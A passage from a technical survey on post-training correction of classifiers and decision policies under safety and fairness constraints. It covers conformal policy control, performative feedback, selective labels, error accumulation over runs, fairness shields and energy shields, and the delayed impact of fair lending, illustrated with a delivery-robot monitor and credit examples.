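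Limiting misses does not limit false alarms. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, illustrate this with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, a Neyman-Pearson rule mostly kept one error rate below its 25% target, while the other was well above 25%. They therefore let the classifier leave uncertain cases undecided, using one threshold for each decision, and they bound both error rates among the cases it decides. An undecided case can go to a person for review, but the robot has to do something while it waits, and standing still on a crossing may be dangerous.

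The same difficulty limits what loss a designer can put into the conformal formula. On a fixed set of cases, flagging more actions never increases the number of missed dangers. Total harm can increase, though, because blocking an action can itself cause harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can rise as more actions are flagged, their method may fail to control it, leaving an expected loss close to the maximum.

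### From classifiers to policies

Exchangeability is hard to maintain once the policy changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) studies controllers for physical systems, where the score compared with the threshold is computed from a whole run. The run depends on the policy, so a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy. The method adds a margin that bounds how much a policy change can shift the scores, which keeps the threshold valid for the next policy.

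Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, found a way to calibrate the change of policy directly. They start with a policy $\pi_0$ already known to meet the risk limit and a new policy $\pi_1$ that performs better but may be unsafe. Without retraining either, they form

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_1(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the situation the policy faces. The cap $\beta$ controls how far the result may depart from $\pi_0$. Suppose that at a certain crossing the old policy drives on 10% of the time and otherwise waits, while the new one drives on 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, driving on gets $\min(0.8, 0.1) = 0.1$ and waiting gets $\min(0.2, 0.9) = 0.2$, so after rescaling the robot drives on a third of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.22 recovers the old policy, and raising it to 8 gives the new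 one.

To choose $\beta$, they reweight each loss recorded under the old policy by how much more or less often the candidate policy would have taken that action. They raise $\beta$ from the safe end as long as the weighted average, plus an allowance for the unseen next case, stays below $\alpha$. The expected loss of the chosen policy is then at most $\alpha$ plus a term that is small when replacing one calibration case hardly changes $\beta$. In a test of designing sequences that resemble biological molecules, the uncontrolled policy's share of infeasible designs rose above 80%, while the controlled policies kept the risk under control and still improved their designs.

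This goes further than ordinary conformal calibration because it accounts for changes in how often the policy takes each action. But it assumes that the distribution of situations stays stable, whereas a robot's actions determine which situations it meets next. Treating a whole run as a single action would extend the guarantee to cover changes in situations, but each run's weight would then be a product over all its steps. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action in a 100-step run, that run's weight is about 14,000, and a few old runs would dominate the estimate.

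*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) uses "policy" to mean a rule for deciding who gets a one-off treatment. If a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, it raises the average outcome, so a rule that maximizes the average would treat everyone. The paper's threshold rule instead ensures that the probability that a new person is both treated and harmed by the treatment is at most $\alpha$. The rule needs no model of the outcomes if the data come from a randomized experiment. The probability is over everyone the rule considers, including those it doesn't treat, so with a limit of 5%, a rule that treats one person in ten could harm half of those it treats.

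### Labels that depend on the policy

All these methods need labels, and for a policy the label itself can change. Whether an action turns out to be dangerous may depend on what the policy does afterwards. The relevant quantity is

$$h_\pi(s,a) = \Pr(\text{harm later in the run} \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi \text{ chooses all later actions}).$$

With $c(s') = 1$ for a harmful state and 0 otherwise, and with the number of steps left counted as part of the state, this equals

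$$h_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p_S(s' \mid s,a)\Big[c(s') + \big(1 - c(s')\big)\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, h_\pi(s',a')\Big].$$

Because $\pi$ appears on the right-hand side, correcting the policy can change the probability of harm.

Suppose the designer labels an action dangerous when $h_\pi$ exceeds 5%. Under the original policy, a robot that enters a crossing late in the green phase hurries across with a 2% chance of harm, so entering is labelled safe. A correction that blocks fast movement makes the robot creep across instead, which raises the chance of harm to 8%. Entering is now dangerous, although the robot, the traffic and the action are unchanged. The correction has invalidated the labels the designer used to fit it. Relabelling under the corrected policy and refitting may change the labels again, and this process is not guaranteed to converge.

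Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, analyse this kind of feedback in a lending model. A bank lends to applicants whose score $x$ is at least $\theta$, and receiving a loan changes the probability of the outcome the bank is predicting:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid X = x) = g_0(x) + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[x \ge \theta].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the effect of the loan, which may relieve or overburden borrowers. The strength of the feedback is $L = \lambda B$, where $B$ is the highest density of applicants at any score. The following results concern the reliability of conformal predictions once the bank has retrained its model until it stops changing. If $L$ is at least 1, no method with finite data can guarantee predictions that are both reliable and informative in every environment with that much feedback. Below 1, the data needed grow in proportion to $1/(1-L)^2$,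 so $L = 0.5$ requires four times as much data as no feedback, and $L = 0.9$ requires a hundred times as much. These are worst-case results, and a particular bank may face an easier problem. If a loan changes the probability by 0.1 and the density never exceeds 2, then $L$ is at most 0.2 and the factor is at most about 1.6.

A cautious designer can also approach the final threshold in steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, begin with a threshold so strict that it causes no loss, collect data under it, and then loosen it a little. They accept a new caution level $\lambda$ only if

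$$\text{observed loss} + \text{sampling margin} + \tau(\lambda_{\text{old}} - \lambda) \le \alpha.$$

The last term on the left guards against the shift that the new threshold will cause. If $\tau$ is large enough, every threshold along the way meets the limit with high probability. The true sensitivity is usually unknown, so the designer has to judge how large $\tau$ must be from knowledge of the field. To assess a looser threshold, the method also needs outcomes for cases that the current threshold rejects, and in many applications nobody observes those outcomes.

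### Outcomes that nobody observes

Statisticians speak of selective labels when a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, as Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, point out, and it knows least about groups that lenders have excluded in the past. A monitor that blocks the actions it flags has the same problem. Of every 1,000 actions on pavements, half of them dangerous, the corrected monitor blocks about 391 and lets through about 188 dangerous ones. Even if every dangerous action that gets through causes visible harm, the log can't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. The detection rate could be anything from 0 to 68%. (It is 62.5%.)

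Lee and colleagues explore lending more often where the model is uncertain, so that the bank learns from the results. In their simulations, this could reduce disparities without making the bank worse off. For the robot, it would mean letting through some actions that may be dangerous, which is much harder to justify when a mistake can injure someone.

Counterfactual equalized odds, the criterion that Mishler and colleagues use, replaces the observed outcome with $Y^0$, the outcome that would have occurred without intervention:

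$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y^0 = y, A = 0) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y^0 = y, A = 1) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1.$$

They illustrate the difference with a simulated school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. As at the Canadian college, students who pass because they were helped look in the records as if they never needed help. Among students who need a tutor, 60% of the minority students already have one, compared with 40% of the majority students. If tutoring rescues half of those who would otherwise fail, a predictor with equal observed error rates identifies only 59% of the minority students who need help, compared with 66% of the majority. If the district assigned tutors by this predictor, minority students would be slightly worse off than before.

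Mishler and colleagues estimate error rates for $Y^0$ by combining a model of outcomes among cases without intervention with a model of who receives intervention. They then solve a linear program like the one in the original correction. On COMPAS data, changing 9% of the scores lowered the false positive rate for black defendants from 43% to 39% and raised it for white defendants from 24% to 42%. The rates converged mostly because more white defendants were falsely labelled high-risk, and the overall error rose from 36% to 39%.

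The method relies on assumptions that fit separate cases better than runs. Every kind of case must sometimes go without intervention, so a monitor that always blocks certain actions provides no data on what happens when they are allowed. For the child-welfare calls, the researchers removed about 20% of cases because an investigation was almost certain. The recorded features must account for any link between receiving intervention and $Y^0$. Intervening in one case must also not affect the outcome of another, an assumption that fails when blocking an action changes where the robot ends up. In a run, "without intervention" is also not fully defined, because the harm that follows an unblocked action depends on which later actions the monitor blocks.

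### Uncertainty about the group

A correction fitted separately to each group can also go wrong if the records misstate who belongs to which group. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied the case where the data used for fitting contain such errors but the correction is applied using the true group. They prove that the correction still does not widen the gap in either error rate if two conditions hold. First, among cases with the same true label and true group, errors in the recorded group must be unrelated to the classifier's output. Second, the shares misrecorded in the two groups must add up to no more than 1, with neither group entirely misrecorded. In a balanced population, the second condition allows group records to be as inaccurate as random guesses. As the records become less accurate, the groups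 look more alike and the correction does less.

If either condition fails, the correction can widen the gap, and a moderate violation of the first condition is enough to do so. The robot could easily violate that condition. If the monitor and the program that labels the context use the same camera, glare may cause the monitor to miss a cyclist and the labeling program to mistake a crossing for a pavement. The robot would also depend on the labeling program while driving, whereas the theorem assumes that the true group is known by then.

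A limit on misses is easier to maintain under this kind of uncertainty. If the robot can't tell which context it is in, it can use the more cautious of the two thresholds, which keeps misses within the limit in both contexts but causes more false alarms. Equalized odds has no similarly safe choice, since an error in either direction can break the equality.

### When a per-decision threshold is enough

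A threshold on single decisions can enforce a safety constraint if actions do not affect later cases, the constraint concerns single decisions, and the distribution of cases is stable. A program that screens scans for tumours nearly meets all three conditions. Flagging one patient's scan does not change the next patient's, and a limit on the share of tumours missed applies scan by scan. The threshold still meets that limit if tumours become more or less common, but a new scanner could change the scores, and someone would then have to recalibrate the threshold.

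The delivery robot doesn't meet the first condition whenever blocking an action changes where it goes next. It doesn't meet the second if the requirement is a trip without a collision, because the 5% miss rate applies separately to each dangerous action along the way. Recalibrating the threshold more often doesn't fix either problem.

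## If every decision meets the constraint, does the whole run meet it?

Every decision can meet a limit while the whole run exceeds it, even when no decision affects a later one. Suppose the delivery robot follows a fixed route and, whenever the monitor blocks an action, pauses briefly and then continues as before. Each action is then separate from the others, but errors accumulate over the many actions in a run.

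### How errors accumulate

If the monitor misses each dangerous action with probability $\epsilon$ and misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss among $n$ dangerous actions is

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If misses are independent and a run contains 100 dangerous actions, a monitor with a 1% miss rate has a 63% chance of missing at least one. With the 5% miss rate discussed earlier, the chance is 99.4%. To keep it below 5% for the whole run, the monitor can miss only about 0.05% of dangerous actions.

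Such a low rate is also hard to verify. The Neyman-Pearson rule requires at least 59 labelled dangerous cases for a 5% limit and nearly 6,000 for a 0.05% limit.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. After the equalized-odds correction, the monitor flags 15.625% of safe actions, so a harmless run of 20 actions passes untouched with probability $0.84375^{20}$, or about 3%, and is interrupted three times on average. Before the correction, the false-alarm rate at crossings was 10%, and 12% of such runs would have passed untouched there. For 90% of harmless runs to pass untouched, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.5%. Long runs therefore require lower rates of both kinds of error, but moving a threshold lowers one rate only by raising the other.

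These figures assume independence, but real errors often share a cause. Suppose low sun blinds the camera on 2% of runs, and the monitor then misses 30% of dangerous actions. On all other runs it misses 0.41%, so the overall miss rate is still 1%. The probability of at least one miss in 100 dangerous actions falls from 63% to 35%, because many of the misses now occur in the same few runs. But a run with low sun has 30 misses on average. More generally, if the miss rate $M$ varies between runs and misses are independent within each run, then

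$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-M)^n\big] \ge \big(1-\mathbb{E}[M]\big)^n,$$

so this kind of variation can only raise the share of runs without a miss.

Other kinds of dependence can do the opposite. If the monitor missed exactly one of the 100 dangerous actions in every run, its miss rate would still be 1%, but every run would contain a miss. The per-action rate establishes only that the probability of a miss somewhere in the run lies between $\epsilon$ and $n\epsilon$. Dividing the run's limit by the number of dangerous actions therefore gives a per-action limit that keeps the run within its own limit under any dependence. For a 5% limit and 100 actions, this gives 0.05% per action, almost the same as the 0.051% allowed under independence.

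When errors cluster, that limit can be much stricter than necessary. Labelling whole runs, rather than actions picked from many runs, shows how much errors cluster. The conformal method described earlier can then treat each run as one case and directly bound the probability that a run contains a miss.

### Equal rates can become unequal

Equal error rates can also become unequal when decisions are combined. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied systems whose parts are each fair in isolation. In one of their examples, each qualified member of group B has a 75% chance of acceptance. In group A, half the qualified members are certain to be accepted and the other half have a 50% chance. Both groups average 75%, so a single decision satisfies equal opportunity.

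Now suppose everyone applies twice and needs only one acceptance, as with applications to two colleges. In group B, the chance of success is $1 - 0.25^2 = 93.75\%$. In group A, it is 100% for half the members and 75% for the rest, an average of 87.5%. Group A's average is lower because its refusals fall repeatedly on the same people, much as the monitor's misses fell on the runs with low sun.

The gap reverses when applicants have to pass every stage of a screening process, even though each stage would satisfy equal opportunity on its own. With two independent stages of this kind, 62.5% of qualified people in group A get through, compared with 56.25% in group B. With five stages, the figures are 51.6% and 23.7%.

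Equal opportunity does survive screening if each stage satisfies it among the people who actually reach that stage. The overall true positive rate in group $a$ is a product of conditional rates:

$$\Pr(\text{pass all} \mid Y=1, A=a) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(\text{pass } i \mid \text{reach } i,\, Y=1,\, A=a).$$

If each stage passes the same share of the qualified people who reach it from every group, the overall pass rates for qualified people are also equal. In the example, the second stage passes 83.3% of the qualified people from group A who reach it but only 75% of those from group B. To equalize these rates, a designer has to calibrate the second stage on the qualified people who reach it, and recalibrate it whenever the first stage changes. Equal rates can still be low. Five stages that each pass 75% of the qualified people who reach them reject about three-quarters of qualified applicants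 overall.

Dwork and Ilvento mainly study individual fairness, which compares people rather than groups. It requires the chances of a positive decision for two people, $u$ and $v$, to differ by no more than a distance $D(u,v)$ that measures how different they are for the task at hand. Suppose that two students are 0.1 apart and that two colleges each independently admit the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2. Each college just meets the requirement. But the students' chances of admission to at least one college are 0.19 and 0.36, which differ by 0.17, more than the 0.1 allowed.

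Individual fairness still holds in some cases. If a set of colleges is already fair in this combined sense and gives everyone at least a 50% chance of some admission, it stays fair when another fair college that admits everyone with a probability of at least 50% is added. A student's chance of total rejection is the chance that the existing set rejects them multiplied by the chance that the new college does, and both are at most one half. Each factor at least halves the difference between students $u$ and $v$ in the other, so the two differences together cannot exceed $D(u,v)$. Safety monitors rarely meet these conditions, because a useful monitor must give most safe actions a low probability of being flagged.

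Decisions that are each fair can also produce an unfair result when they compete for the same slot. Suppose an employer bids to show a job advertisement to two equally qualified people with probability 0.5 each. A grocery company bids with probability 0.8 for one of them, because that person has just had a child, and with probability 0.2 for the other. If the grocery company wins whenever both companies bid, the new parent sees the job advertisement 10% of the time and the other person sees it 40% of the time. Dwork and Ilvento propose picking one of the two companies at random before either bids, then using only that company's decision. If each company is equally likely to be picked, both people see the job advertisement 25% of the time, but the slot stays empty more often.

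Correcting the group averages in such a system may not help the people it disadvantages. If the employer notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for women, it mostly reaches women the grocery company is not trying to reach. Men and women can then see the advertisement at equal rates while new mothers still rarely see it.

### Two fair periods can make an unfair whole

Groups can also have equal acceptance rates in every period but unequal rates over the whole run. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives an example based on demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates. The version below has ten applicants per period.

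| Period | Accepted from group a | Accepted from group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 1 | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| Second | 9 of 9 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Both together | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.8 |

With $T$ applicants per period, the combined gap is $1 - 2/T$, so longer periods widen it. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison within every part of the data differs from the same comparison across the whole. It occurs here because most of group a applied when the employer accepted everyone, and most of group b applied when it accepted no one.

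The effect can also occur when the employer accepts some applicants and refuses others in each period. Suppose 10 members of group a and 90 of group b apply in the first period, and the employer accepts one from each group. In the second period, 90 members of group a and 10 of group b apply, and the employer accepts all but one from each group. The gap in acceptance rates is about 0.09 in each period but 0.8 overall.

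If each group sends the same number of applicants in every period, the problem disappears, because the overall difference in acceptance rates is then the average of the differences in each period. When the numbers are nearly balanced, the breach can be very small. For example, suppose five members of a and four of b apply in the first period, and the employer accepts three from a and two from b. In the second period, four members of a and five of b apply, and the employer accepts two from each. The difference in acceptance rates is 0.1 in each period and 0.111 overall.

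### Constraints that depend on the history

Whether a decision meets a requirement can depend on what happened earlier in the run. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, call such requirements non-Markovian, because the current state and action are not enough to assess them. They describe two ways to distribute 80,000 doses of vaccine over four months. In one plan, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and country B receives 20,000 in each of the last two. In the other, each country receives 10,000 doses every month. Each country receives 40,000 doses under either plan, but the first plan leaves B without vaccine for two months.

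Whether an allocation is fair can depend on when it is checked. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish long-term fairness, which is assessed only at the end of the run, from periodic fairness, which is assessed at regular intervals such as months. Anytime fairness is assessed at every step, and bounded fairness at moments that meet some condition, such as the delivery of each further million doses. The first vaccine plan is fair in the long term but not month by month.

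A corrector usually doesn't need the entire history to assess such a requirement. To divide doughnuts equally among three children, it only needs to know how many each child has received. Adding those counts to the state makes the requirement Markovian again, as Murphy's point about enlarging the state suggests. Alamdari and colleagues use this idea to train new policies. For correction after training, the program that receives the policy's decisions can keep the record outside the policy.

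For safety, such a record could be a running total of risk. Suppose the corrector can estimate, before each action, the probability that the action will cause harm, given everything that has happened so far. It allows the action only if adding this probability to those of the actions it has already allowed keeps the total below 5%. If the estimates are correct and the substitute for a blocked action is harmless, the probability of harm during the run is at most 5%.

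Limiting the total risk of a run is more flexible than limiting the risk of each action. A run with 97 actions that each carry a 0.01% risk and three that each carry a 1% risk has a total of 3.97%, so the corrector can allow them all if the limit for the run is at least that high. A limit of 0.05% per action would block the three riskier ones. The total has to be made up of estimated risks rather than observed mistakes, because the monitor cannot count the dangerous actions it misses, and keeping a total does not help it detect more of them.

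### How fairness shields plan for the end of a run

A gap between two rates is harder to control than a running total, because it can rise or fall with each decision and the last few applicants can push it over the limit. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) introduces correctors, called shields, that account for this. Before each final decision, the shield receives the applicant's group $g$, the classifier's recommendation $r$ and the cost $c$ of changing that recommendation. After $T$ decisions, the gap must be at most $\kappa$ in every possible run, not only on average. Among the shields that ensure this, the method finds one with the lowest expected total cost.

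For demographic parity, the shield needs four counters: how many people from each group have applied, $n_a$ and $n_b$, and how many it has accepted, $n_{a1}$ and $n_{b1}$. Let $v(n)$ be the lowest expected future cost when the counters stand at $n$. At the end of the run,

$$v(n) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \left|\dfrac{n_{a1}}{n_a} - \dfrac{n_{b1}}{n_b}\right| \le \kappa, \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

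At every earlier step,

$$v(n) = \sum_{g,r,c} \theta(g,r,c)\, \min\big\{ v(n_{g,r}),\; c + v(n_{g,1-r}) \big\}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the probability of each combination of group, recommendation and cost, and $n_{g,y}$ denotes the counters after a member of group $g$ receives decision $y$. The first option in the minimum keeps the recommendation and the second reverses it. Because an unfair ending has infinite cost, an option also has infinite cost if some possible order of later applicants would leave no fair ending, and the shield avoids it.

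Computing $v$ separately for every sequence of applicants and decisions would take time that grows exponentially with $T$. But $v$ is the same for any two histories with the same counters, so they can share one table entry. For demographic parity, the number of entries grows at most in proportion to $T^4$, so the running time is polynomial. For 100 decisions, the calculation took about one second and 30 megabytes of memory on a desktop workstation.

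Cano Córdoba gives an example from hiring. A company reviews 50 candidates and allows the acceptance rates of two groups to differ by at most 0.2. After 48 candidates, it has accepted 12 of 24 from group a and 17 of 24 from group b, a gap of 0.208. The classifier recommends accepting the next candidate, from group b. If the shield leaves that decision unchanged, the company can meet the limit only by rejecting the last candidate if they are from group b and accepting them if they are from group a. If the shield changes it to a rejection, either decision about the last candidate will meet the limit.

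The better choice depends on the costs. Suppose the classifier is equally likely to recommend accepting or rejecting the last candidate, and reversing that recommendation costs 0.5 on average. Accepting the current candidate then has an expected future cost of 0.25. The shield should refuse this candidate only if refusing costs less than 0.25, which would mean the classifier was not very sure of its recommendation.

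The guarantee holds even if $\theta$ is inaccurate, as long as it gives nonzero probability to everything that can happen. If the designer misjudges how common each kind of applicant is, the shield may interfere more than necessary, but the gap will still be within the limit.

A shield always exists for such constraints because accepting everyone, or refusing everyone, produces a gap of zero. An unusual order of applicants can force the shield close to this trivial solution. Suppose the limit is below $1/T$ and the first $T-1$ applicants all come from group a. If the shield accepts some of them and refuses others, a final applicant from group b will break the limit whether accepted or refused, because group b's acceptance rate will be 1 or 0. To guarantee the limit, the shield must therefore accept all the earlier applicants or refuse them all.

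The shield can also treat similar people differently because of who came before them. In the hiring example, the candidate from group b may lose the job because the company accepted many earlier candidates from that group. Dwork and Ilvento show that a constraint on the whole selection can make such unequal treatment unavoidable. Suppose group B has five times as many members as group A, the groups are equally able, and half the places must go to A. If A has exactly enough members to fill that half, all of them get in, but only one in five members of B do.

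### How well fairness shields work

Cano and colleagues tested their shields on Adult, COMPAS and two datasets of credit decisions, German Credit and Bank Marketing. They trained classifiers in five ways, four of which aimed to reduce unfairness, and set limits between 0.05 and 0.2. Each run had 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity. The classifiers never exceeded the limit with a shield, but without one they exceeded it in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity.

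The loss of accuracy varied greatly. With a limit of 0.1, Cano and colleagues report the following average losses for classifiers trained only for accuracy.

| Dataset and groups | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, by gender | 1.9% | 11.7% |
| Bank Marketing, by age | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| COMPAS, by race | 1.0% | 18.9% |
| German Credit, by gender | 0.5% | 54.4% |

Training for fairness often reduced the number of interventions needed. On Adult, one such method cut the accuracy lost to enforcing demographic parity from 1.9% to 0.4%. It made much less difference for equal opportunity on German Credit, where every classifier lost more than half its accuracy.

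The German Credit result is close to what refusing every applicant would achieve. Cano Córdoba defines the loss as a share of the original accuracy, which was 76%, so a 54% loss leaves an accuracy of about 35%. Refusing everyone would give 30%, because 70% of the applicants in the data deserve credit. In his later runs, looser limits of 0.15 and 0.2 reduced the loss to 38% and 25%, respectively.

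Equal opportunity probably requires so much intervention because the shield learns whether an applicant was truly positive only after deciding. It has to allow for every possible outcome, so it intervenes even when the gap would have turned out to be small. Cano Córdoba's measurements are consistent with this, since the average gap with a shield was 46% of the limit for demographic parity but only 27% for equal opportunity.

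To enforce equal opportunity, the shield also needs outcomes for the people it refused, so that it can count how many of them were truly positive. When outcomes are observed only for people who were accepted, as in lending, it cannot keep these counts without another source of outcomes. Demographic parity avoids this problem because its counts use only groups and decisions.

### Keeping the record from one period to the next

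A shield that plans for 50 decisions does not automatically control the gap after 100 or 500. Cano and colleagues compared three ways to extend it over repeated periods:

- Static-Fair uses the same shield in every period and resets its counters each time. Two periods that each meet the limit can then break it together, as in the example with ten applicants.
- Static-BW also resets the counters, but it keeps both groups' acceptance rates inside one fixed interval no wider than the limit. A group's overall rate is a weighted average of its rates in the separate periods, so it stays inside the interval too.
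- Dynamic carries the counters forward and computes a new shield at the start of each period.

Static-BW rules out the ten-applicant example, where both groups' rates jump from 0 to 1. But its guarantee holds only if every period includes enough members of each group. With an interval of width 0.1, each group must have at least ten members, because a single decision changes a smaller group's rate by more than 0.1. In the Bank Marketing data, only 2.6% of people belong to the smaller group, so a period of 50 decisions includes one or two of them on average. When a period has too few members of either group, Static-BW has no fairness requirement to enforce and may stop intervening.

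The experiments covered ten periods of 50 decisions and used classifiers trained only for accuracy.

| Version | Met the limit, demographic parity | Met the limit, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | 95.7% | 100% |
| Static-BW | 83.1% | 56.4% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% |

Static-Fair did well even though the condition for its guarantee never held, so severe cases like the ten-applicant example seem to be rare in these data. Static-BW did worse despite its stricter rule, because many periods had too few people from one group. For demographic parity, Dynamic also lost the least accuracy. On COMPAS, with race as the group and a limit of 0.1, it lost 0.5%, compared with 2.0% for Static-Fair and 8.4% for Static-BW. Most of its losses came in the early periods, and as the record grows, each new decision has less effect on the overall rates.

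Even Dynamic can't guarantee in advance that it will meet the limit for every order of arrivals. Suppose the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates must be at most 0.1, and the shield has accepted one of two applicants from group a and 49 of 98 from group b, so the gap is zero. If the next 99 applicants all come from b and the last comes from a, the acceptance rate for a will become either one third or two thirds. The rate for b cannot be within 0.1 of both. Reaching the nearer one may require overriding the classifier's recommendation, and the order of arrivals may change which one is needed.

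### Energy shields

Fairness shields make a deterministic choice at each step, which can leave the gap close to its limit for a long time. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes shields that intervene at random, and more often as the decisions drift from a chosen value. In the simplest example, a website shows an advertisement from either company A or company B, and the shield tracks $\mu$, the share of advertisements so far that came from A.

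The intervention probability comes from a bowl-shaped function $\zeta(\mu)$, which the paper calls an energy function by analogy with physics. It is zero at a point $k$, called the pivot, and never falls as $\mu$ moves away from $k$ in either direction. If A's share is above the pivot, the shield replaces an advertisement from A with probability $\zeta(\mu)$ and leaves those from B alone. At or below the pivot, it does the reverse. If the website would choose A with probability $p$, the probability after correction is

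$$f(\mu) = \begin{cases} p + (1-p)\,\zeta(\mu) & \text{if } \mu \le k, \\ p\,\big(1-\zeta(\mu)\big) & \text{if } \mu > k. \end{cases}$$

Over time, A's share settles at the value $\mu^*$ for which $f(\mu^*) = \mu^*$. Suppose the website would choose A 65% of the time but the desired share is 50%. At a share of 50%, the shield must replace 23% of A's advertisements, since $0.65 \times 0.77$ is about 0.5. In the long run, it changes 15% of all decisions, the fewest any corrector could change to reduce the share from 65% to 50%. The pivot must be below 50%, because the share settles between the original rate and the pivot.

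The long-run guarantee is that the share converges to $\mu^*$ with probability 1. It gives no date by which every run will have come close. For shorter periods, Cano and colleagues bound the probability that the share lies outside a tolerated interval $[L,U]$ after $t$ decisions:

$$\Pr(\mu_t \notin [L,U]) \le e^{-t(L-\mu^*)^2/32} + e^{-t(U-\mu^*)^2/32}.$$

The bound assumes that the original rate and the pivot both lie inside the interval, and it applies only after an initial period. It is also loose. For an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and a long-run share of 0.5, it is still above 100% after 100 decisions and falls below 5% only after about 11,800. To choose a shield for practical use, the method therefore calculates exact probabilities for earlier decisions and uses the bound only for later ones. It then searches for the gentlest energy function that meets the requirements.

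A version for two groups controls the difference between their acceptance rates in the same way and converges similarly in the long run. Its short-run bound is weaker when one group is small, because that group's rate takes longer to settle. If the original rate is fixed but unknown, the shield can estimate it from past decisions and still converge to the target.

If the original rate keeps changing, the shield can no longer guarantee that the share converges to one value, but it can still keep the share within an interval in the long run. With $\zeta(\mu) = 4(\mu - 0.5)^2$, the shield replaces a quarter of B's advertisements when A's share is 0.25, so at least a quarter of new advertisements come from A even if the website never chooses it. The same argument applies at 0.75 with A and B swapped, so the share eventually stays between approximately these two values. A steeper function in the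 experiments narrows the interval to about 0.43 to 0.57, but the shield intervenes more often.

Cano and colleagues compared energy shields with the earlier fairness shields on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, using 18 combinations of dataset, group and classifier. All the shields had to keep the demographic parity gap below 0.15, and the energy shields also aimed for a long-run gap below 0.075. The averages after 500 people were as follows.

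| Shield | Final gap | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Static-Fair | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shield achieved the smallest average gap, but it had a stricter target. Dynamic's average gap was well below the 0.15 limit, and it changed only about a quarter as many decisions, so it is the better choice if only that limit matters. The energy shield is more useful when the designer wants the gap to keep shrinking, but it may take more than 500 decisions to reach the long-run target. On German Credit, with gender as the group and a classifier trained only for accuracy, the final gap was 0.095.

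### What both methods assume about later cases

The main results for both kinds of shield assume that decisions do not affect who applies next. Fairness shields use a fixed distribution $\theta$ of applicants and recommendations, and energy shields require fixed decision rates to converge to a target. If refusing members of one group discourages others from applying, both assumptions fail.

A fairness shield for a single period still meets its limit on the counted gap, because it accounts for every order of applicants that $\theta$ allows. However, it may no longer change decisions as little as possible, and the gap covers only people who apply, so it can be small even if many have stopped applying. An energy shield, by contrast, loses its guarantee of reaching the target, although the wider long-run interval for changing rates may still apply.

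Cano and colleagues suggest that the dynamic program for fairness shields could use a distribution that depends on the history. The table of values stays the same size if that distribution depends only on the counters, but if it also depends on other past events, such as which applicants the bank refused last year, the shield has to record those events, and the table can become too large to compute.

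## What happens when corrected decisions change the cases that come next?

The assumption that decisions don't affect later applicants is false for lending. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and either borrower may apply again. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether a fairness constraint still helps a disadvantaged group when these changes in credit scores are taken into account.

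### One round of lending

The model has two groups, A and B, of which A is disadvantaged. A share $w_j(x)$ of group $j$ has credit score $x$, and the bank lends to these people with probability $\tau_j(x)$. They repay with probability $\rho(x)$. If repayment changes a borrower's score by $c_+$ points and default changes it by $c_-$, the expected change is

$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1 - \rho(x)).$$

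The bank's expected profit has the same form, with a gain $u_+$ from repayment and a loss $u_-$ from default. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves the score unchanged, so the mean score of group $j$ changes by

$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x w_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

In their tests on real credit scores, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's expected score if $75\rho > 150(1-\rho)$, which means the repayment probability $\rho$ is above 67%. The bank breaks even at 80% if a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, and at 91% if it costs ten times. At the 4:1 ratio, loans to people with a repayment probability between 67% and 80% would raise their expected scores but lose the bank money on average.

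Liu and colleagues prove that, in this model, a bank that only maximizes profit can't lower a group's mean score if the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's. In that case, it lends only to people whose scores are expected to rise.

Liu and colleagues plot an outcome curve, which shows $\Delta\mu_j$ against the share of the group that receives loans, assuming that the bank lends to the highest scores first. Its slope is the expected change in score for the next person in line, so the curve rises while that person's repayment probability is above 67% and falls once it is below. If lending continues far enough, the curve can drop below zero, which means that the group's mean score ends up lower than if the bank had lent to nobody. They call this active harm. Relative harm means that the group does worse than it would under a profit-maximizing bank.

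### How equal opportunity can lead to too much lending

Suppose group A is 18% of the population, and everyone in group B repays with probability 90%. In group A, 30% of people also repay with probability 90%, but the other 70% repay with probability 50%. A default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns.

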